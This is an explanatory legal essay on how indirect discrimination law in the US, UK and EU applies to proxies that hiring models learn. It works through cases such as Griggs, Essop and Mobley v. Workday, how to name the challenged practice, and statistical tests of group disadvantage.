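# Applying indirect discrimination law to proxies that models learn

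## What indirect discrimination law asks and what a learned proxy is

Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without justification. Members of a protected group share a protected characteristic, which is a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age or disability. Lawyers in the United States call this disparate impact discrimination. Courts built the doctrine around rules that people wrote, such as a diploma requirement or a minimum height. Employers, lenders and public authorities now also sort people with machine-learning models, which derive their criteria from data. Some of those criteria are proxies for sex or race, although nobody chose them.

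The founding case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, decided by the United States Supreme Court in 1971. The opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, concerns a power station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where every job paid less than any job in the other four departments. Since 1955 it had also required a high school diploma of anyone starting outside Labor. When it dropped the racial bar in 1965, it extended the diploma rule to transfers out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new recruits to the other departments. A few months later it let existing staff without a diploma transfer if they passed the Wonderlic test of general intelligence and the Bennett test of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were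 near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

Neither requirement mentioned race, but in North Carolina in 1960, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. For the tests, the Court relied on an earlier finding by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII. It had found that 58% of white candidates passed a set of tests that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett, compared with 6% of Black candidates. The Court attributed the gap to the inferior education that Black pupils had long received in segregated schools.

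The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, and the Court of Appeals upheld the requirements for that reason. The Supreme Court did not dispute the finding, and noted in the company's favour that Duke Power paid two thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. The Court still reversed the decision, because Congress had aimed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". An employer whose rule shut out Black workers had to show that the rule bore a manifest relationship to the job, and Duke Power could not. It had adopted both requirements without any real study, on a general belief that they would improve the workforce. White employees who had joined before the diploma rule and never met it were doing their jobs well, and the company was promoting white non-graduates roughly in proportion to their numbers.

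### The definitions in three legal systems

Congress wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII only in 1991. According to HR-Guide's *EEO*, a reference page on United States employment law, the Supreme Court had ruled in 1989 that employers needed only to produce evidence of a business reason, and the 1991 Act overturned that part of the ruling. The provision is section 2000e-2(k) in govinfo's *Title 42*, the official text of that part of the United States Code. Critics such as Morenoff (2026) question whether disparate impact liability fits the rest of the statute.

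The European Union's counterpart for race is Article 2(2)(b) of *Council Directive 2000/43/EC*, usually called the Racial Equality Directive. The United Kingdom's definition is in section 19 of the *Equality Act 2010*. All three texts set out the same four stages. A claimant identifies a practice and shows that it disadvantages a group. The defendant may then justify the practice, and the justification can fail if a less discriminatory alternative would have served the same aim.

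| Stage | European Union, Art. 2(2)(b) | United Kingdom, s. 19 | United States, § 2000e-2(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | An "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" | A "provision, criterion or practice" that the defendant also applies, or would apply, to people without the characteristic | A "particular employment practice" |
| Group disadvantage | People of a given racial or ethnic origin would face a "particular disadvantage" that others would not | It puts, or would put, people who share the characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the claimant with them | It causes a "disparate impact" tied to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin |
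| Justification | A legitimate aim, pursued by appropriate and necessary means | A proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim | Job related for the position and consistent with business necessity |
| Alternative | Part of the question whether the means are necessary | Part of the question whether the means are proportionate | A separate route to liability, if the employer refuses to adopt the alternative |

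The last row does not show a structural difference between EU law and Title VII. Tobler (2022) explains in *Indirect discrimination under Directives 2000/43 and 2000/78*, a report for the European Commission, that a measure counts as necessary only if no other measure with less or no disparate effect would achieve the same aim. A European defendant who overlooked such an alternative has therefore failed to justify the practice. Under Title VII, an employer can prove business necessity and still lose if the claimant then puts forward an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt.

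The laws also differ in coverage. Title VII governs employment. The Racial Equality Directive covers employment, education, healthcare, social protection and the supply of goods and services, including housing, but only for racial or ethnic origin. The European Union has a separate Gender Equality Directive for sex. *Algorithmic discrimination* (Kelly-Lyth, 2025) quotes a passage from it that follows the same formula as the Racial Equality Directive, with "persons of one sex" in place of persons of a racial or ethnic origin. Section 19 of the British Act covers eight characteristics in a single provision: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation.

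Since January 2024, section 19A of Britain's Equality Act 2010 has let a person who lacks the protected characteristic bring a claim if the practice puts them at substantively the same disadvantage as the people who have it. This is particularly relevant to models because one that marks down phrases common in women's CVs also marks down men who use those phrases, and section 19A may give those men a claim.

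Direct discrimination, which United States lawyers call disparate treatment, is a separate wrong. It means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. An employer who rejects applications because they come from women commits it, and can seldom defend it. The *Equality Act 2010* offers a general justification defence to direct discrimination only where the characteristic is age, and Title VII bars employers from pleading business necessity against a claim of intentional discrimination. European direct discrimination requires no intention, as Kelly-Lyth sets out, while disparate treatment requires either an intention or an explicit classification by the characteristic. Some proxies track a characteristic so closely that European courts treat their use as direct discrimination, but most proxies that models learn track it less closely and have to be judged by their effects.

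### How a model learns a proxy

Duke Power's managers knew they had a diploma rule, but the user of a machine-learning model may not know what its rules are, because the model learns them from past cases. Developers assemble a large set of these cases, each with features and a label. For a CV, the features may simply be the words in it. The label records the outcome the developers want to predict, such as whether a recruiter called the applicant back. A training program then adjusts the model so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. If the recruiters called back more men than women, anything in a CV that helps to tell men from women also helps to predict callbacks, so training gives it weight even if the data has no field for sex.

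In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) make the general point that if the outcome to be predicted is associated with a protected characteristic, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the association. The obvious precaution is to leave the characteristic out of the data, which computer scientists call blindness. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, reports that researchers have little faith in it, since a learning algorithm can effectively rebuild the missing attribute from the others. It may do so by combining features that each seem harmless. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that later admitted girls. Once enough women have graduated, attendance alone is a weak indicator of a person's sex. Age alone is also a weak indicator, but a former pupil above a certain age must be a man.

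Prejudiced past decisions are one source of such proxies. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applicants and trained it on admission files from earlier years. The program disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background, much as the human selectors had. Amazon's CV-screening tool, which became notorious in 2018, had a similar problem. According to *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021), it had learned from the company's hiring history that men were more likely to be hired, and it told men's CVs from women's by wording such as "executed" and "captured", which men used more often.

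Accurate records can also produce a proxy, because the choice of what to predict can introduce bias. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, they will be late more often, and a model that predicts punctuality will rank them lower even when they do the job better.

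A CV can still reveal a person's sex after someone has tried to remove the signs of it. Parasurama and Sedoc measured this effect in 709,000 real CVs from applicants to eight American IT firms. They matched men with women of similar experience, education and skills, so that a classifier could not succeed just by noticing that the two sexes held different jobs. They then scored how well a classifier could tell the sexes apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple word-counting classifier scored 0.85 on the original CVs and 0.75 after the researchers removed names, gendered words and hobbies. A language model that could pick up style and context scored 0.82 on the same stripped CVs. The researchers had to delete the 40,000 features most indicative of sex to bring the score close to chance, and the CVs had become less useful for screening well before that point. These results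 probably overstate how well deletion works, because the researchers did not retrain the classifier after each round of deletion to let it find new clues.

The surviving clues can be ones that no human reviewer would think to list. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had commercial and open language models write German CVs from 30 real job-seeker profiles, each combined with 40 different names. They removed the names, made gendered job titles neutral and trained a simple classifier to predict the sex of the original name from the remaining text. It was correct for 88% of CVs written by Google's Gemini, 83% for ChatGPT and 67% for a mid-sized version of the open model Qwen. The strongest clue was the word *Fachkraft*, a neutral term for a skilled worker, which the language models used more often when the name was a woman's. For men, ChatGPT tended to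 use *Fachmann*, which means much the same. Almost no trace remained of whether the name was Turkish or German, so the strength of a proxy has to be measured separately for each characteristic. These results come from CVs that language models wrote after being given a name, and they may not apply to CVs that people write themselves.

A learned proxy is harder to challenge than a criterion that someone chose, such as a minimum height for a job. HR-Guide lists height and weight requirements among the practices open to a disparate impact challenge. A height rule is easy to challenge because it is a single sentence, somebody adopted it for a reason, and anyone with a table of average heights can work out that it excludes more women than men. A learned proxy may consist of small weights on hundreds of words. Nobody at the company adopted it or can recite it, and it may change when the developers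 retrain the model. A manager can truthfully say that the firm has no rule about sex. That is no defence after *Griggs*, but a claimant still has to find out what to complain about.

### Proxy capacity and proxy use

People use the word "proxy" for two things. Tschantz contrasts "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" with "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race". The first sentence describes a correlation in the world and would be true even if no lender had ever built a model, while the second describes what one model does.

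Proxy capacity is how well a protected characteristic can be recovered from a feature or set of features. In a widely used data set drawn from the 1994 United States census, one column gives each person's relationship to the householder. Weerts and colleagues found that almost everyone with the entry "Husband" is male. That entry therefore has very high proxy capacity for sex, regardless of how the data are used.

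Proxy use is how far the model's output depends on that feature or set of features. In a simple linear model one can read it off the formula. Suppose a scoring model computes

score = 2 × (years of experience) + *c* × (1 if the entry is "Husband", otherwise 0).

If *c* is zero, the model does not use the entry, even if the entry clearly reveals a person's sex. If *c* is 3, being a husband counts as much as a year and a half of experience. Large models have no single number to inspect, so an investigator has to change the input and observe the effect on the output.

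Both quantities come in degrees, and capacity alone proves little. Weerts and colleagues point out that skin colour is visible in photographs of faces, but this doesn't mean that every system working from photographs uses it to anyone's disadvantage. Tschantz warns that there are so many ways to measure association that an auditor could search for one that makes almost any feature look like a proxy. Leininger and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own figures, describing recoverable sex as a precondition for biased screening but not direct evidence of it.

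*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested both capacity and use. The researchers wrote 100 CVs for jobs in Singapore, then made 4,000 variants that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, chosen to suggest one of four ethnic groups and one of two sexes. Language models recovered the intended sex and ethnicity with scores above 0.9 out of 1, which shows capacity, though this was unsurprising because the markers were deliberately stereotypical. When 18 models compared or scored the candidates, they tended to favour the markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Qualifications were identical within each job, so the markers must have affected the outcome, which shows use. Real applicants' CVs rarely contain such clear markers, so the size of the effect in an actual hiring round remains uncertain.

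### An invented hiring example

In an invented case, an employer uses a model to screen CVs without giving it any applicant's sex. One thousand women and one thousand men apply, and the model passes 300 of the women and 450 of the men.

A rejected applicant who sued would cite the screening as the practice and the 150 missing women as the disadvantage. The employer would reply that it needs capable staff and that the model finds them. She might answer that a different model would find them just as well while passing more women. She would not have to show that the employer meant any harm.

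We cannot tell from the two counts, 300 and 450, why the model passed fewer women. It may have learned to reward phrases that men use more often and that have no bearing on the work. Or the women in this pool may more often lack a certificate that the job really requires, and the model may have learned to select for it. The employer's defence will be very different depending on which explanation is true.

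## Naming the practice and the party responsible

The rejected applicant in the invented example would cite the screening as the practice, but a court may ask her to be more exact. She could challenge the choice of what the model should predict, the training that set its weights, the score an applicant needed to pass, or the manager's decision to use the model on real people. Her choice affects what she has to prove and what the employer has to justify. She also needs a defendant. The company that rejected her is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model to decide about people, but it may have bought the model from a vendor.

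### What a claimant can name

The whole model is the easiest practice for a claimant to name, because she can prove its results without knowing any of its weights. But the employer can then defend the model on its average performance. If high scorers tend to do the job well, the model looks job-related, even if some of its weights track nothing but sex.

A claimant who names a single feature as the practice, such as gaps in employment, is in a stronger position on justification. The employer must then explain why gaps matter for this job, and she can propose an obvious alternative, dropping the feature. But she needs access to the model to find the feature, and she may fail to prove causation. If the model also has data on part-time work and parental leave, removing the gaps may hardly change who passes, because the other features carry much the same information.

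The claimant could instead name the learned pattern, the combination of features that stands in for sex. This is the most accurate description of a learned proxy, and it answers the objection that no single word matters. It is also the hardest to write into a claim, because an expert has to find the pattern first, and retraining may have changed it by trial.

The training target is the outcome that the developers chose for the model to predict, and it usually stays the same when they retrain. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, cites a widely used American health-care algorithm that gave Black patients lower risk scores because it treated past spending as a proxy for need. Anyone can criticise the choice of target without examining the model's internal workings. In the hiring case, the applicant would argue that the employer should have predicted who does the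 work well instead of whom its recruiters would call back. That argument bears directly on whether the model suits the employer's aim. She would find it harder to show that the target caused the disadvantage. The clearest way is to train a second model on the same CVs with a different target, but she is unlikely to have the data.

The cut-off score most resembles the rules that courts already know, such as Duke Power's pass marks. Scores that produce a wide gap at one cut-off may produce a narrow one at another, so moving the cut-off can be an easy alternative. But a claim about the cut-off leaves the ranking unchanged, so it does little for women if the model ranks them too low throughout.

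She could also name the decision to deploy the model. This makes it clear who was responsible, and if recruiters passed more women when they read CVs by hand, she can use the old process as a comparison and an alternative. Otherwise it adds little to naming the model. Some courts may also doubt that a decision taken once is a practice.

A claimant can plead several of these together. Swisher mentions *Harper v. Sirius XM Radio*, a 2025 Michigan case in which the complaint alleges that the company screened applicants with software from the vendor iCIMS. The complaint also lists features correlated with race that the software allegedly used, including schools, employment history and zip codes. In this pleading, the tool is the practice and the features help explain its effect.

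### The American requirement of a particular practice

The Supreme Court developed Title VII's requirement of a "particular employment practice" in cases where employers had relied largely on judgment instead of fixed rules. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), a Texas bank had no formal criteria for promotions and relied on its supervisors' judgment. It turned down Clara Watson, a Black teller, for four promotions and gave each to a white candidate. The Court held that disparate impact law covers subjective judgment as well as tests and diplomas, because otherwise an employer could escape *Griggs* by replacing written rules with discretion. Four justices added that the claimant must isolate the specific practice responsible for the disparity.

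A majority adopted that view a year later in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*. At the Alaskan salmon canneries, Filipino and Alaska Native workers held most of the unskilled jobs and white workers held most of the better-paid ones. The workers blamed several practices at once, including nepotism, a preference for rehiring and separate hiring channels. The Court required them to show that each challenged practice had a significant disparate impact.

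When Congress rewrote the law in 1991, it kept this requirement but added an exception. If the claimant demonstrates that the elements of a decision-making process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. Congress also provided that an employer need not justify a specific practice if it shows that the practice does not cause the disparity. An employer can use this defence against a claimant who names one feature of a model, by deleting the feature, rerunning the model and showing that the disparity remains.

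It is debatable whether a model fits the exception. An employer could argue that software is easy to take apart, since an expert can remove any input and run the model again. The claimant could answer that removing inputs one at a time is misleading when they can substitute for each other. But she may not need the exception. Congress named a short memorandum as the only legislative history that courts may use on this point, and it allows "functionally-integrated" components of the same test to count as one practice. Its example is *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), where Alabama required prison guards to meet both a minimum height and a minimum weight. A model that combines a hundred features into one score is arguably one practice for the same reason.

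In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women complained about pay and promotion at a company that left both to local managers. The Court refused to let them sue as a class because the women had not identified a common way in which all those managers used their discretion. The ruling was about class action procedure, although lawyers often cite it on what counts as a practice. The Court also said that if an employer had used a biased testing procedure, every applicant whom the test might have harmed would share a common question. This helps people who challenge models, because a model that scores every applicant is much closer to a test than to thousands of managers making their own decisions.

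### The broader British and European notion

In Britain and the European Union, the claimant has to identify a "provision, criterion or practice", which need not be particular. The Equality Act 2010 does not define the phrase. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the Act, tells tribunals in its employment code of practice to read it widely, to cover informal policies and some discretionary decisions. A claimant can also name a process with several parts. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the Supreme Court let civil servants challenge an entire promotion test without explaining why their group failed it more often.

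In *Ishola v Transport for London* (2020), a disability case, the Court of Appeal held that a one-off act counts as a practice only if it shows how the employer treats similar cases or would treat one in future. A model that scores every applicant clearly meets this test, but a decision to deploy it for a single recruitment round might not. This is another reason to name the model, rather than the decision, as the practice.

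In December 2020, a court in Bologna ruled on an automated shift-booking system in a case that branches of the Italian union federation CGIL brought against the delivery company Deliveroo. Riders booked their shifts through an app, and those with the best statistics could book first, at 11 a.m. on Mondays. The others had to wait until 3 p.m. or 5 p.m., when many of the good shifts had gone. Riders lost points on one statistic, reliability, if they missed a booked shift without cancelling at least 24 hours before. The system ignored the reason, so a rider who missed a shift to join a strike lost as many points as one who overslept.

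The court found that Deliveroo had indirectly discriminated against riders who took part in strikes, because Italian law protects people's beliefs and the court read that to include trade union activity. It ordered Deliveroo to pay €50,000. The company had argued that its system took no account of why a rider was absent. The court noted that the company did make allowances in some situations, such as a fault in the app, so it could have made others.

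Deliveroo's staff had written the 24-hour rule, and the unions could quote it in court. Suppose the company had instead trained a model on past shifts to predict who would turn up, and the model had learned to give low scores to riders who had been absent on strike days. The unions would have had no rule to quote. They could still have named the ranking system as the practice under the European definition, but they would have needed figures on its results, whereas the actual court could reason from the text of the rule.

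### Is the model one practice or a hundred?

Two essays that the *Stanford Law Review* published in September 2026 take opposite views of whether American law can cope with this. Swisher thinks that disparate impact doctrine "founders on the proxy problem". If an algorithm relies on a hundred features, some of which correlate with race, the disparity may come from how they interact rather than from any single feature, so it is unrealistic to ask a claimant to isolate one. Even if she finds one, such as her zip code, the employer can reply that it legitimately predicts something else, such as commuting time. Swisher wants lawmakers to adopt a statistical test of how much the model's output as a whole reveals about a protected characteristic.

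Kim and Eisler argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that the law is better suited to algorithms than to the human decision-makers for whom Congress and the courts designed it. The obstacle in *Dukes* was that thousands of managers made thousands of separate judgments, which nobody could rerun. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, and an expert can run it on a population, change the inputs and run it again. The algorithm is therefore the particular employment practice that the statute requires claimants to identify. Language models add some randomness, but Kim and Eisler say the overall pattern remains stable, citing a study that used them to evaluate about 361,000 CVs and found consistent racial and gender disparities. They think claimants have lost out mainly because they can't get the data.

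In the invented example, which side is right depends on what the model learned. If it gives higher scores for phrases more common in men's CVs, deleting any one phrase would probably change very little, as Swisher predicts, and a claimant who had to name a phrase would lose. But running the same CVs through the same model again would produce the same result, and a court that accepts the model as the practice doesn't need to know which phrases caused it. If the model instead selects for the certificate that fewer of the women hold, one feature accounts for most of the gap, and the employer will want to name it because a certificate is much easier to defend than an unexplained score.

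The dispute is therefore over who has to break the model down into its features. If the court requires the claimant to identify a feature, she has to do this before her case can begin. If the court accepts the whole model as the practice, the employer has to do it to justify the result. Kim and Eisler seem to have the better reading of the statute, because Swisher cites *Wards Cove* for the requirement and Congress softened that ruling in 1991. But Kim and Eisler are too optimistic about the facts. They describe an algorithm as a single, fixed process, while a commercial product may bundle several models that the vendor updates and each customer configures differently.

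### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case raises that difficulty. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software since 2017 and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m.

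The first important ruling is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Judge Rita Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true and decide whether they could support a claim. Title VII and the federal age and disability discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether it uses software or people to do so.

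During the hearing, Lin had asked Workday about a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling them that it does so. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If vendors were not liable either, Lin reasoned, nobody would be. But if an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over forty, she added, the company that made the spreadsheet would not be the employer's agent, because its product takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley's separate argument that Workday was an employment agency failed because he had found the vacancies himself.

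Mobley identified the use of algorithmic tools to screen applicants as the practice he was challenging. Workday objected that the tools differed from one employer to the next. Lin found it plausible that they shared a common component, given how many employers across different industries had rejected him. She also found it plausible that the software could infer his race and age from his degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and his graduation in 1995. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate, but said he could ask to restore the claims if such evidence emerged. She did not rely on the reason Swisher gives for the dismissal, that an algorithm has no intent.

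Age claims can proceed as a collective action, which people join by opting in. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to notify applicants aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". Under Lin's definition of that phrase, Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, not recommended the person, and either passed the result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically. An applicant could qualify, for example, after being rated "low" by the Candidate Skills Match tool, which compares a CV with a job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. An applicant whom the software screened only on criteria that the employer had chosen could not qualify, because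 Workday would then be no different from a company that makes spreadsheet software.

Workday argued that its AI might affect applicants differently at different companies. Lin answered that a policy can have a provable overall effect even if some of the employers show none. Kim and Eisler cite her description of the AI system as a "unified policy" to support their argument. But at this stage Mobley only had to make substantial allegations, and Lin expressly left Workday free to prove later that its system does not operate in a unified way. HR Dive reports that Lin later told Workday to give an outside administrator a list of the employers that had switched on its AI features, so the administrator could check who was eligible to join.

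The rulings of 2026 have made it harder to prove what the tools do. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, describe an order of 29 May by Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler. She ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias tests of Candidate Skills Match. The tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, adds that Workday had not relied on the tests in its defence. If a company tells the court that its tests found no bias, it may have to disclose them. Judge Lin left the privilege ruling in place on 24 June.

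Beeler also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data. CDF Labor Law (2026) traces this to Workday's standard contract, under which the customer owns its content. Lin asked for a second look at whether Workday possessed the data, since they were on its servers. According to *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026), the court ruled in July that Workday did not possess the data, because each customer's data sit in a separate account that Workday may not freely open. Maatman and colleagues note that, meanwhile, some of the third parties from whom the plaintiffs had demanded data told them to ask Workday. The plaintiffs did obtain Workday's official returns on the make-up of its own workforce, because Workday hires with the same tools. A claimant who names the vendor's model as the practice may therefore still have to collect the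 results from hundreds of employers.

The plaintiffs did better on the scope of their claims. On 22 June 2026 Lin let them proceed under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that this law makes a vendor liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin also allowed one plaintiff to argue that the software picks up "proxy indicators" of illness. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment history as an example. She rejected a new theory that Workday was liable as a direct employer, because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add it. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether job applicants, as opposed to employees, can bring disparate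 impact claims about age, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The plaintiffs asked on 14 September 2026 to proceed as a class action. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. The plaintiffs challenge three features, and Workday says two companies built them, trained them on different data and left each customer to configure them. It also says the plaintiffs report being rejected or hearing nothing in the same way from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not. If so, a long run of rejections is weak evidence that the AI caused them. But most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so this comparison cannot show whether older applicants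 fared worse where the AI was enabled.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate.

### Dividing responsibility between vendor and deployer

The vendor's AI is easy to distinguish from the employer's own criteria when a manager types in a rule, but much harder when a model learns from the employer's past decisions. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports that the plaintiffs allege Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, and that Workday denies this. If a model did learn to prefer men in this way, the vendor would have supplied the means of applying a preference that came from the employer. In 2025 Lin left open how far any disparity reflects employers' preferences, and said the plaintiffs could address the question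 with evidence common to the whole group.

An employer can still be liable for a model it buys from someone else. Title VII covers both employers and their agents, though Mobley chose to sue only the vendor. In Britain the deployer is usually the obvious defendant, because section 19 of the Equality Act covers whoever applies the practice to the claimant. The Act also makes employers liable for what their agents do with their authority, and the agents are liable too, but a software vendor may not count as an agent. In *Kemeh v Ministry of Defence* (2014), the Court of Appeal applied the ordinary law of agency and refused to treat a subcontractor's employee as the ministry's agent merely because she did work for its benefit. The Racial Equality Directive has no rule on agents, so vendors' liability elsewhere in Europe depends largely on national law.

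If the employer in the invented example had bought its model, and the vendor's training of the model had produced the preference for men's phrases, an American claimant could rely on Mobley to sue both the vendor and the employer. If the employer had instead told the software to reject anyone without the certificate, the vendor would have supplied little more than a spreadsheet, and only the employer would have to justify the requirement.

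## Showing that a group is put at a disadvantage

Once the applicant has named the model as the practice, she has to show that it puts women at a disadvantage, usually by counting outcomes. She must decide whose results to compare (the pool), how to divide those people into groups, and which outcome to treat as success, and any of these choices can change whether the count shows a disadvantage.

### Pool, groups and outcome

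In Britain, the pool for comparison usually consists of everyone the practice affects. The Supreme Court explained why in *Naeem*, which it decided together with *Essop* in a judgment reproduced in Employment Cases Update's *Essop & Ors v UK Border Agency* (2017). The case concerned an imam who worked as a prison chaplain on a pay scale that rose with length of service. The Prison Service had no salaried Muslim chaplains before 2002, so Muslim chaplains had less time to climb the scale. In April 2011 they earned £31,847 on average, compared with £33,811 for Christian chaplains. The Employment Appeal Tribunal compared only chaplains who had joined since 2002 and found no discrimination. Lady Hale, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, held that the pool had to include every chaplain the pay scale affected.

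She also quoted another judge's principle, from an earlier stage of *Naeem*, that a pool must not incorporate the condition in dispute. In the invented example, the pool is therefore all 2,000 applicants. If the model selects for the certificate, counting only people who hold it, as the employer may want to do, would hide the effect the claimant is complaining about. The pool would be different if the employer had rejected everyone without a certificate before running the model, because the model would then never have affected those people.

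Dividing applicants by sex is fairly simple, but there are more ways to divide them by ethnicity. In *Essop*, the consultants who analysed a promotion test put all non-white candidates into one group, although they had a finer breakdown, because a larger group gives more reliable statistics. But when ethnic groups are combined, one group's good results can hide another's poor results.

The applicant should measure the outcome by who passed the model's screening, since that is the practice she is challenging. The employer might prefer to count who got a job, especially if its interviewers later favoured women. The US Supreme Court rejected this kind of defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). It let Black employees challenge a written test that they had failed more often than white colleagues, even though the employer went on to promote a larger share of its Black candidates than of its white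 ones.

### The four-fifths rule and statistical significance

The invented model passed 300 of 1,000 women (30%) and 450 of 1,000 men (45%). The impact ratio is 30/45, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. The rule comes from guidelines that American federal agencies issued in 1978. The Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has proposed to rescind them. The rule never bound the courts, which often give more weight to statistical significance.

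A significance test measures how easily chance could have produced the gap. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use the standard test for comparing two proportions:

z = (*m* − *w*) ÷ √[ *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*M* + 1/*W*) ]

Here *m* and *w* are the selection rates of men and women, *M* and *W* are the numbers of each who applied, and *p* is the overall selection rate. In the example *p* is 37.5%, the square root is about 0.0217, and z is 0.15 ÷ 0.0217, or about 6.9. By convention a z of 1.96 or more is significant, because a gap that large would turn up less than one time in twenty if the model favoured neither sex. A z of 6.9 practically rules out chance.

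Chance can affect the difference between men's and women's scores even when a model gives the same CV the same score every time, because it affects who applies. A small firm might receive unusually strong applications from men one spring and from women the next.

Suppose that only 20 women and 20 men apply, and the model passes 6 women and 9 men. The rates are still 30% and 45% and the impact ratio is still 0.67, but z is only about 1.0. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in three. Even if this is the same model and it affects women exactly as before, she cannot prove the disadvantage from these figures. A non-significant result is not evidence that the model is fair. She could combine data from several hiring rounds that used the same version of the model, or run it on a larger set of CVs, if she can get the records.

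Very large samples produce the opposite problem, because even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49% give a z of about 4.5, although the impact ratio is 0.98. The ratio measures the size of the gap, while z measures how strong the evidence is that a gap exists. Bommasani and colleagues therefore count a disparity only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant. The guidelines are more flexible. They allow agencies to act on a ratio above 0.8 if the difference matters both statistically and practically, and to disregard a lower ratio based on only a few people.

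### "Particular disadvantage" in Europe

European law sets no fixed ratio for how large the gap between groups must be. The leading case concerned a British rule from 1985, which raised to two years the service employees needed before they could claim unfair dismissal. Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez, each dismissed after about fifteen months, argued that fewer women than men could meet the requirement. The High Court agreed that the rule affected more women but did not think the effect was disproportionate. The Court of Appeal disagreed and found indirect discrimination.

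When the House of Lords asked for the correct test, the European Court of Justice told national courts in *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999) to ask whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than men could satisfy the rule. The Law Society of Scotland's *Unfair dismissal* sets out the method, which is to work out the proportions of men who can and cannot comply and compare them with the same proportions for women.

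In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had the necessary two years. The European judges did not think this gap looked considerable, but they said that a gap too small to be considerable might be enough if it persisted for a long time. A majority of the House of Lords found that the gap had persisted, but the government won because the Lords accepted its justification.

The impact ratio in 1985 was 0.89, so the rule would have passed the four-fifths test. But 31.1% of women fell short of two years, compared with 22.6% of men, so women were about 38% more likely to be excluded. The disparity looks smaller when one compares success rates than when one compares failure rates. This matters particularly for lenient models, because if a model passes almost everybody, the impact ratio will be close to 1 even when most of the people it rejects are women.

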